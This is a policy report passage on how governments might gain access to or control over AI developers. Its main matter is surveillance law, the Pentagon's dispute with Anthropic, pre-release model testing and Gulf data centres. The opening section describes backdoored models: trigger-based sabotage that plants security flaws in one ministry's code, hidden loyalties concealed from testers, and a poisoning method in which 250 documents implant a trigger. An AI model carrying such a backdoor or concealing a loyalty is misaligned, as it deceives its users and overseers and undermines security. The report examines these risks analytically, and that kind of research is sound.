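A government could also tamper with the model itself. The simplest way would be to train it to react to a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or the name of a ministry. For example, a model that writes software might leave a subtle security flaw whenever it recognises that ministry's code, but work normally for everyone else. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because testers would have to include the trigger by chance.

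A hidden loyalty is more general. A model with one would favour a particular person or government whenever it had a good opportunity, and conceal this the rest of the time. It might recommend one country's suppliers a little too often, or quietly help a leader seize power, which worries some researchers most. Testers would have no single phrase to find. But the model would have to judge when to act, which is harder to train and gives it more chances to be caught.

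An attacker can plant a trigger by poisoning the training data, much of which comes from public web pages that anyone can write or edit. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the data. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning them seemed to require an unrealistic number of documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs barely changes with model size. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen word fragments. The documents were meant to make a model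 write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size tested, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. An intelligence service or an amateur could write that many documents in an afternoon.

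Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They trained one existing model to switch from English to German, and another to answer harmful requests, but only after a trigger. In the second case, the number of poisoned examples still mattered most, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Developers often get data for this later stage of training from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

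The result falls far short of showing that a frontier model could be made secretly loyal. The largest models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch were far smaller than today's leading ones, and the planted behaviours were simple. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German trigger. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the full later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and earlier studies disagree on this. They also did not test hidden loyalties, which may need many more examples or a different method.

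So a government could probably write enough documents to plant a backdoor. Making the behaviour useful, precise and durable is harder, and a government would do better with an insider who could edit the later training data or the finished weights. The insider could also test the trigger before release, which someone planting web pages cannot do.

Investigators can find a model's hidden objective in at least some cases. In an exercise that Anthropic reported in March 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue one and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, as most customers do, failed.

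## Legal powers to compel a company's secret cooperation

An agency that can order a developer's staff to help has less need to recruit an insider or tamper with a shipment. The United States, Britain and Australia all have laws that grant such powers, usually with a ban on telling the affected customers. Legislators wrote most of these laws for phone and internet companies, so it is often debatable how far they apply to AI developers.

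### How a secret order works in the United States

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. It does not require a separate court order for each person. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs Congress, sets out most of the procedure in *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025):

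1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification. It contains their rules for choosing targets, searching the results and limiting what agencies keep about Americans.
2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, reviews the rules. It can order changes or approve them for up to a year.
3. The government serves a directive on a company, which must provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition" and protect its secrecy. The government pays the company, and the law shields it from customers' lawsuits.
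4. Analysts choose targets and send the company identifiers, such as email addresses. No judge approves the individual targets.
5. If the company objects, it can ask the surveillance court to change or cancel the directive. The government can ask the same court to enforce it, and the court can hold a company that still refuses in contempt. The loser can appeal to a special review court, and then to the Supreme Court.

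The company may consult its lawyers and involve the employees it needs, but it cannot tell the target or the public. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the privacy group anoni.net, cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

PRISM is the NSA's name for the part of this collection that goes through internet companies. Slides that Snowden leaked in 2013 listed nine of the companies, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and Yahoo, and described collection "directly from the servers". The companies denied giving the NSA direct access. An official watchdog with access to classified records reported in 2014 that the government sends a company an identifier and the company returns the messages to and from it. This account is probably more accurate than the slides. In 2011 the surveillance court found that the NSA collected more than 250 million internet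 communications a year under Section 702, about 91% of them through PRISM.

In late 2007, Yahoo refused to obey directives issued under a temporary law that preceded Section 702, arguing that the Constitution required individual warrants. The surveillance court ordered it to comply in April 2008. When Yahoo tried to delay complying while it appealed, the government asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. After 12 weeks the total would have been about $7.2 billion, roughly Yahoo's revenue for the year. Yahoo began complying in May and lost its appeal in August, without having seen a classified part of the government's case. The public learned that Yahoo was the company only in 2013, and learned of the proposed fine only in 2014.

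### A wider law, and then no law

In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that an unnamed company, reportedly a data centre operator, did not qualify as a provider under Section 702, and the review court agreed. Congress responded in April 2024 by extending the law to any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. It exempted homes, restaurants, community facilities and public accommodation such as hotels. Critics pointed out that the wording could cover an office landlord. The Justice Department promised to apply it only to companies like the one in the court case, but a later administration could drop that promise.

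The change matters to AI developers that rent computers in a data centre. An agency might now serve a directive on the data centre instead of the developer, and the secrecy rules would stop the data centre from warning its customer.

The 2024 law was due to expire in April 2026, but Congress passed short extensions. The last ran to 12 June and passed the House by 261 votes to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden said that the surveillance court had found "major compliance problems" that March. CyberScoop reported that the Justice Department was appealing because the ruling blocked certain tools for analysing communications. On 11 June the House failed to pass another extension, as Roll Call reported in *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and Section 702 lapsed the next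 day.

The collection continued because the court had reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March. In *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Congressional Research Service explains that existing directives still bind companies and that the court can still enforce them. It cites the 2008 ruling against Yahoo, in which the court enforced directives after the law behind them had expired. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can run until 17 March 2027. It is less clear whether the government can serve a directive on a company that had none before the lapse. The transition rules preserve directives already issued, but they also preserve the authorisations under which officials issue directives. A young AI developer might therefore be able to challenge a new directive on grounds that were not available to Yahoo.

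In November, intelligence chiefs and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, wanted to restore it before the newly elected Congress took office. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, and expected the incoming Democratic majority to reform the program instead. Congress had not settled the matter by 18 November, and the law was still lapsed in early December.

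Without a renewal, the government will generally need a court order for each target after March, and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An executive order may offer another route. In June two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft one, if necessary, to fill the gap.

### Letters without a judge, and the Defense Production Act

The FBI can demand some records without going to court. A national security letter, signed by a senior FBI official, requires a communications company to hand over a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, but not the contents of messages. The official can ban the company from disclosing the letter by certifying that disclosure might, for example, endanger national security or interfere with an investigation. The company may consult a lawyer and challenge the letter. If the company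 objects to the ban, the government has 30 days to ask a judge to uphold it.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill government orders ahead of other customers' when national defence requires it. It also lets officials demand information from industry, and President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report on how they trained and tested their largest models and how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the Act against Anthropic a year later. The Act does not generally ban disclosure, but the government can classify the details of a particular order. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, a penalty that matters much more to executives than to a large company.

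### Britain's notice to Apple

Britain can issue technical capability notices, which Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group, describes as secret orders that compel a company to change its services so that the government can use its investigatory powers. The home secretary consults the company before issuing a notice, and a senior judge has to approve it. The company needs permission to reveal that the notice exists. It can ask for a review, but since 2024 companies have not been allowed to make changes during a review that would reduce investigators' existing access. A notice only makes the company able to help, and agencies need a separate warrant to obtain anyone's data.

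In January 2025 the government reportedly served Apple with such a notice over Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that stores the keys to most of a user's iCloud data only on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read that data even with a warrant. The Washington Post reported the demand in February, and Apple withdrew the feature in Britain the same month. Apple also complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance. The government wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025 after receiving objections from the press and members of the US Congress.

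The first notice reportedly covered users worldwide. Britain withdrew it after American officials protested, then reportedly issued a second one limited to British users. Apple's home government had helped to protect customers outside Britain, but British users remained exposed. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that Apple had gone back to the tribunal to challenge the narrower notice.

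On 19 November 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), the tribunal stated publicly that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". Ministers had argued that even confirming the notice's existence would harm national security. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the tribunal inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind some of the press reports. The tribunal kept the notice's contents secret and has not yet decided whether it is lawful. Apple disputes that the law can be used to regulate the security features it offers, and argues that the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, expects a hearing in the first half of 2027. Despite its money and American political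 support, Apple needed almost two years to get official confirmation of an order that newspapers had already described.

### Australia's and Germany's laws

Under Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018, an agency can ask a company for voluntary help, order it to use abilities it already has, or, with the approval of two ministers, order it to build a new one. The law covers almost any electronic service with a user in Australia. A company that refuses an order can be fined about A$10 million, and an employee who reveals one can go to prison for five years. Agencies still need a warrant for data that would otherwise require one. In the law's first years, police relied mainly on voluntary requests and issued no orders to build anything, according to published figures, which exclude the intelligence agencies.

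The Act forbids any demand for a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. A weakness introduced only into technology connected with a particular person does not count as systemic. Critics doubt that companies can always create such a targeted weakness without also creating a systemic one.

Germany's approach does not depend on the company's cooperation. In late 2025, German media reported on a draft law that would let the BND hack foreign providers such as Google and Meta if they refused to hand over data. Parliament passed a much broader intelligence reform on 13 November 2026 by 308 votes to 190. *German parliament passes law giving spy agencies hacking, sabotage powers* (Martin, 2026) reports that the reform allows the agencies to hack foreign systems. It is unclear whether the final text kept the rule on uncooperative providers.

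The BND may not need that rule. A law passed in 2021 already let it enter the systems of communications and internet providers abroad without their knowledge to collect messages. When the government proposed that law, eco (2020), the German internet industry's association, objected that it would give the state a strong incentive to acquire knowledge of flaws in widely used software and keep them secret.

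Beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) attributes the 2026 reform mainly to increased spying and sabotage by Russia, China and Iran. The ministers' arguments do not suggest that they had American AI developers in mind. But hacking does not require the BND to serve a company with a notice that the company could challenge, so a developer might never know that the BND had used this power.

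### The arguments over these powers

Governments compare the powers to ordinary police searches. A British spokesperson said after the Apple ruling that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, car or parcels, and that the online world is no different. The American government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. Beck-aktuell reports that Germany prevented several planned terrorist attacks in recent years only because foreign services, including American ones, supplied the decisive tip.

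Critics of Section 702 object mainly to how the government handles Americans' messages. When an American writes to a target, the agencies collect the message too, and the FBI can later search the collected messages for that American without a warrant. By the FBI's count, such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, so tighter rules have probably helped. The warrant that critics want would not protect foreigners, who are a large share of any leading AI developer's customers.

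The two sides also disagree about how valuable the powers are. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, said in an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that accepting any avoidable risk was irresponsible.

Technical critics object that, as with other backdoors, hackers can also use access built for the police. In 2024, US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several American phone companies and copied some information that police had requested under court orders. Requiring a judge's approval does not reduce this risk.

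Governments have a strong case for compelling a company's secret cooperation when an agency wants a particular suspect's messages, and I expect few people would object to a warrant for a terrorist's chatbot history. The case is much weaker when the agency wants a copy of a model, because the copy would not identify any plotters.

### Four demands on one developer

Suppose a government is interested in an engineer in Lyon who uses an American developer's chatbot. It might want the engineer's past conversations, a live feed of new ones, a copy of the model's weights, or a secretly altered model. The table is an interpretation of the statutes, because no court appears to have published a ruling on the use of these powers against an AI developer.

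| Demand | Section 702 directive | National security letter | Defense Production Act | British notice with a warrant | Australian notice with a warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past conversations | Probably | No | No | Probably | Probably |
| Live monitoring | Probably | No | No | Probably | Probably |
| Copy of the weights | No | No | Disputed | Probably not | Probably not |
| Secretly altered model | Disputed | No | Disputed | Disputed | Possibly, for one user |

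An American agency could probably get the past conversations under Section 702 while its certification lasts. The law covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, which describes a chatbot developer well, so it could apply even if lawyers might argue about whether typing to a machine counts as communication. A national security letter would produce only the engineer's account details. Police investigating a crime could use an ordinary search warrant, as American investigators did in 2025 to get a ChatGPT user's data from OpenAI in a child abuse case. British agencies investigating a serious crime can send orders directly to American companies under a treaty in force since 2022, as long as the orders do not target Americans or anyone in the United States.

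Live monitoring of the engineer's account would require little extension of Section 702, because PRISM already delivers new messages as well as old ones. Monitoring every user for a particular topic would be harder to justify, because it looks similar to collecting messages that merely mention a target, which Congress banned agencies from doing under Section 702 in 2024.

Yahoo's experience suggests that American law may allow the government to make a company secretly search its users' data. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had secretly scanned all its users' incoming email for a string of characters that American intelligence officials wanted. Yahoo called the article misleading. The New York Times reported that the order came from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. According to Reuters' sources, Yahoo's security team found the scanning program within weeks and at first thought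 hackers had installed it. An AI developer's security staff could make the same mistake, or their managers could tell them to stop investigating.

A government would find it harder to compel a company to hand over the weights, because they are not anyone's messages. The nearest American precedent is Lavabit, a small email company that the FBI ordered in 2013 to hand over its encryption keys so that agents could monitor one customer, widely understood to be Snowden. The keys would have exposed every other customer too. A judge fined the company $5,000 a day until its owner surrendered the keys, and the owner then closed the service. The case shows that a court may order a company to give up its most valuable secret to reach one person, but that reasoning does not extend to weights, which would not help anyone read the engineer's messages.

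That leaves the Defense Production Act, which might not cover model weights. Its regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a developer that sells only access to its models could say it does not supply weights. Congress also let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. But the Commerce Department can override the usual grounds for rejection, and the Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities as well as place orders. The government might have to pay compensation either way, because the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property.

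An altered model raises the hardest legal questions, though the change could be technically simple. A developer can give one account a different model, or add hidden instructions to that user's conversations, without affecting anyone else. Outside testers would find nothing wrong with the version they used.

In 2016 the FBI got a court order requiring Apple to write software that would weaken the security of a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple objected that the law did not allow this and that forcing engineers to write code violated their freedom of speech. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case, so no higher court settled the question. In 2017 the intelligence agencies told Senator Wyden that they did not need the surveillance court's approval before directing a company to alter its encryption under Section 702. They had not yet asked the court to enforce such a directive.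 Ordering a developer to make its model give a targeted engineer misleading answers would go further than either case, because it would deceive the target as well as expose him.

Australia's law comes closest to allowing an agency to make a company secretly alter the model that one engineer uses. An agency can demand that a company modify a service, substitute one service for another and conceal the change. A version altered for the engineer alone might also fall outside the ban on systemic weaknesses, though the agency would still need a lawful purpose and any necessary warrant. The same change to the model that everyone uses would probably be unlawful.

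### What developers' transparency reports disclose

OpenAI publishes counts of government requests for user data twice a year. It reported 71 requests for the second half of 2024 and disclosed data from 132 accounts. For the first half of 2025 it listed 119 requests for account information, 26 for content such as conversations, and one emergency request. The numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but they were growing quickly. Anthropic publishes similar figures. Both companies' reports count requests for user data, so a demand for weights or an altered model would not appear in them.

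The reports contain much less information about secret orders. American law lets a company publish the number of national security demands it has received only in broad bands. If it reports a single half-yearly total, the lowest band is 0 to 249, so a company that received none and one that received 200 would publish the same figure. A company can list surveillance-court orders separately from national security letters, but it must then wait 540 days before including the first order for a new product, so a developer that received its first order for a new chatbot in January 2026 could not include it until July 2027.

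## How governments have pressed AI developers for access and control

Surveillance laws let agencies demand particular people's data. In 2026 the American government went further, using contracts, export controls and requests for early testing to seek a say in how customers use AI developers' models and when the public gets them.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own.

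That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put a similar clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations.

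The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

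Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon (Fortune, 2026).

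Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two laws. The risk assessment was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's refusal, its ability to change Claude's safeguards and weights, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which was, according to press reports, the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January. Michael thought the company might disable its software during a future operation. Anthropic called the incident a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that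 the company did not object to that use.

### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Anthropic sued on 9 March in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington, where one of the two laws required it to file. On 26 March, Judge Lin blocked the measures challenged in California, including one designation. The Washington court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, so it stayed in force. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict".

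#### The California ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that this meant covert acts, not an open disagreement about a contract. She also found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivering it. The company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. By then, the government had stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access.

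Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public and had thereby violated its freedom of speech. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with the company.

#### The appeals ruling

On 25 September the Washington court ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority gave "manipulate" the neutral meaning of controlling skilfully and "deny" that of declining to allow something, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

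Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions were irrelevant.

Anthropic had argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that it could still affect military operations through the next version of Claude. AI models go out of date quickly, so the Pentagon has to keep adopting new ones, and Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each through training. If it trained a future Claude to refuse certain military tasks, the model might stop in the middle of an operation. On this reasoning, a developer's ordinary control over its own model becomes a security risk if the developer is willing to use that control to limit what the military can do.

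Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as covering only deceptive, subversive acts, because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a narrower meaning.

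The judges' worry about future versions of Claude has some technical basis. Ordinary testing can miss a hidden trigger, so the Pentagon cannot be sure it would catch a tampered update. But the same is true of every other developer's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government also had little evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model.

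The reasoning could also lead governments to demand much more. If the risk comes from a developer's control over training, a contract clause does not remove it. A government that took this risk seriously would want to inspect or direct the training.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to rehear the case. He based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

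### The June order and the models that followed it

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order required the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark to measure how well AI models can hack. The agencies also had to design a framework under which developers could volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release.

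NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* cites a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". According to Just Security, even without that clause the president would have needed an existing law or a new one from Congress to require a licence.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. More than 100 American institutions had regained access to Mythos by the end of the month, and both models were available again on 1 July.

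People close to the debate disagree about the reason for the directive. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes it to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not seriously frightened and were continuing the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic. It cites the history of the feud but no direct evidence.

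OpenAI's experience suggests that the feud is not the whole explanation. The company had a Pentagon deal and no comparable quarrel with the administration. Yet on 26 June, according to RANE (2026), it confirmed that its new GPT-5.6 models would go first to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. OpenAI said that the process should not become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best route to a wider release. Two weeks earlier, the administration had forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw two models, so it may not have needed to threaten OpenAI explicitly.

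In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took OpenAI's case as settling whether Washington was singling out Anthropic or setting a policy for the whole industry. An October Lawfare article also called the result a de facto licensing system.

The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The White House described it to staff from leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Techdirt, citing Axios, reports that the government will test models' hacking abilities and then share the models with federal agencies and "trusted corporate partners". The framework reportedly excludes open models, which anyone can download. The White House would not disclose the test criteria or which models the framework covers,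 and The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details. A developer outside those briefings might not know whether the framework applies to its next model.

### What government testers receive

Testers with ordinary interface access send prompts to a model on the developer's computers, as customers do. The developer can normally record the prompts, notice unusual activity and end access. Testers can learn more from a version without safeguards, which answers dangerous requests that the public version would refuse. Testers who have the weights can keep the model after the test ends.

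The main civilian government testers of AI models are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute. Both have worked with developers through voluntary agreements. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had given them versions of Claude ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with documents about its defences and live scores from the filters that detect misuse. OpenAI wrote the same month that it had given the British institute models with some safeguards removed and let it read the reasoning of an internal safety monitor. The testers reported weaknesses, and the companies fixed many of them.

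Neither company mentioned handing over weights, but these are the companies' own summaries, and the detailed terms are mostly unpublished. The summaries also predate the June order, so they may not describe what the security agencies now receive.

Anthropic supervises the Pentagon's use of Claude much less closely. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and has no access to it afterwards. Its limits on military use are purely contractual, because it cannot see violations or technically prevent them. A working copy of the weights is therefore on computers that Anthropic does not monitor. The cloud provider may well protect that copy from Pentagon staff, but Anthropic would depend on others to tell it if someone took the weights.

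Testing against a classified benchmark may require a similar arrangement for unreleased models. Officials cannot send secret questions to an ordinary commercial server, so they presumably need the model on a system cleared for secrets. Anthropic has already put an earlier version of Claude in a top-secret environment so that the US nuclear weapons agency could test the model's knowledge. If the June framework works this way, a 30-day test could put a new model's weights where the developer cannot see them before any customer has used the model. The developer could ask for its own cleared staff to supervise.

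A government could also gain a lot without the weights. In 30 days, an agency could use an unreleased model to search widely used software for zero-days before the software's makers had access to the model. Sharing models with "trusted corporate partners" might help some of those makers fix flaws first. But without published rules, outsiders cannot tell whether a signals intelligence agency may use a model for its own operations during a test.

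By mid-April, according to news reports cited by Lin, the NSA had begun deploying Mythos, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was defending its designation of Anthropic in court at the time.

British testers are in a weaker position than American ones because they need the developer's agreement and the American government can also block their access. The June directive covered all foreign nationals, which would include the British institute's staff unless officials made an exception.

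### Procurement and regulation, or coercion

The argument for treating the Pentagon dispute as ordinary procurement is that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to fight wars. Joel Thayer of AFPI, which supported the government in court, argues that a company can decline military business but cannot become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

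This is a good argument for buying from another company, and Anthropic accepted it. It had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said at the appeals hearing that the government could simply not buy the model.

Hegseth's ban on contractors went beyond refusing to buy Claude, because it also threatened Anthropic's business with companies whose use of Claude had nothing to do with the military. Anthropic feared that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than 100 corporate customers contacted it with concerns. A company with less money might have given in before a judge ruled.

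The two courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, but neither finding rules out coercion. Lin found that officials were punishing Anthropic's speech. The appeals court found that they excluded the company for refusing a contract term, which is arguably closer to coercion, because a company can avoid that penalty by accepting the term. The government can reasonably reply that the refusal revealed a risk and the exclusion dealt with it. That reply explains the exclusion from military systems better than it explains Hegseth's ultimatum, because a signed contract would not have reassured officials who feared secret sabotage.

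The June measures can be compared with the regulation of aircraft and medicines, which governments inspect before allowing sales. A model that is good at hacking could harm people who have never dealt with its developer. Anthropic itself had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as Transformer acknowledged.

Critics object mostly to how the government intervenes. The James Madison Institute warns that officials who can block a developer's revenue can extract unrelated concessions, such as changes to what a model will say. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a pattern of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Publishing the rules on who must submit a model and what happens afterwards would answer much of this criticism, because developers and courts could then check whether officials were treating competitors alike. The government has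 a fair reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train for them, but that reason does not apply to these rules.

None of these events clearly meets this report's working definition of an attack, because the government is not publicly known to have obtained or altered any developer's assets covertly or by compulsion.

| Event | What the government gained | An attack? | What could change the answer |
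|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ultimatum | Nothing from Anthropic, which refused | No, but an attempt at compulsion | Evidence that a developer altered its model under a similar threat |
| Export-control directive of 12 June | Withdrawal of two models, but no known copy or secrets | No | Evidence that Anthropic had to hand over or alter something to have the ban lifted |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Influence over who received the model first | Probably not | What officials told OpenAI would happen if it refused, and whether they obtained a copy |
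| Framework for early access | Access to unreleased models, in an unknown form | Unclear | Whether a developer can safely refuse, and whether agencies can keep the weights |

The Pentagon ultimatum comes closest. Hegseth threatened to damage Anthropic's unrelated business, which counts as compulsion under the definition. But Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon did not get the terms it wanted. The courts gave Anthropic only partial protection. The Washington designation was in force for more than six months before the judges ruled on it, and they accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections afterwards.

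The early-access framework is harder to judge because it depends on whether developers are free to refuse. The best test would be for a leading developer to decline a review and release its model on schedule. The framework would look voluntary if the government did nothing, and compulsory if it issued an export-control directive a few days later, especially if officials had not raised any specific danger beforehand. No leading developer appears to have tried this, and after June, a company that depends on a new model for much of its revenue has good reason not to.

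## Friendly countries as hosts and investors

The American government had so much influence over Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 partly because both companies are based in the United States. A foreign government gains some of the same influence when a developer hosts models in a data centre in that government's country. It can revoke building permits or staff visas, or cut off the power, and its police can enter the data centre under local law, so it may not need to hack anything.

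Chips must load a model's weights to run it, so a developer that serves customers from a data center in Abu Dhabi has to keep at least one copy of the weights there. It could limit the site to older or smaller models, but many customers will want the newest model.

### Who owns and runs the data centres

The largest project is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would need about as much electricity as five large nuclear reactors produce. The first part is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. The Emirati AI company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle will operate it, according to Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to a Reuters story in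 The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). As security adviser, he would presumably have a say in any Emirati decision to spy on OpenAI, which would be operating in his company's data center.

EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported on 26 October 2026 that the first 200 megawatts were still expected to start operating by the end of the year. It is not publicly clear which models OpenAI will run there.

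Microsoft was already using chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Microsoft, 2025). It had licences to import chips equivalent to 81,900 Nvidia A100s. Microsoft did not mention model weights, but OpenAI's were very probably in the country. This is less certain for Anthropic's, because Microsoft was then sending some requests for Claude to computers outside its own data centres.

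Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes Humain's plan for a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) reports that Humain announced another 84 megawatts in October, including 50 for an American customer it did not name.

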